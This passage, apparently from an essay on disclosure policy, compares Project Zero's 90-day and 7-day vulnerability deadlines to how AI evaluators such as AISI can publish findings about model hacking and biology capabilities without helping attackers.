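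A 90-day deadline would have been reckless in that case. Project Zero can publish because a fix usually exists by then, but replacing the affected cryptography will take years. The companies could still have promised smaller disclosures by particular dates. For instance, independent cryptographers could examine the work in confidence and publish their opinion of its severity. People would then not have to rely on the companies' word alone, and an attacker would learn little that the first announcement hadn't already revealed.

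Project Zero shortens its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 7 if attackers are already using a flaw, because secrecy then does more to keep defenders ignorant than to stop attacks. The same reasoning supports being more open about a hacking capability once an open-weight model has it. Anybody can test Kimi K3.1 Pro, so AISI gave away little by publishing what the model can do. Testers should be more cautious with biology, because describing which steps a model got right could help somebody who has the model but lacks the skill to check its answers. They can still publish how many volunteers took part in a study, how much better they did with the model's help and how uncertain that result is, without naming the organism or describing the procedure.
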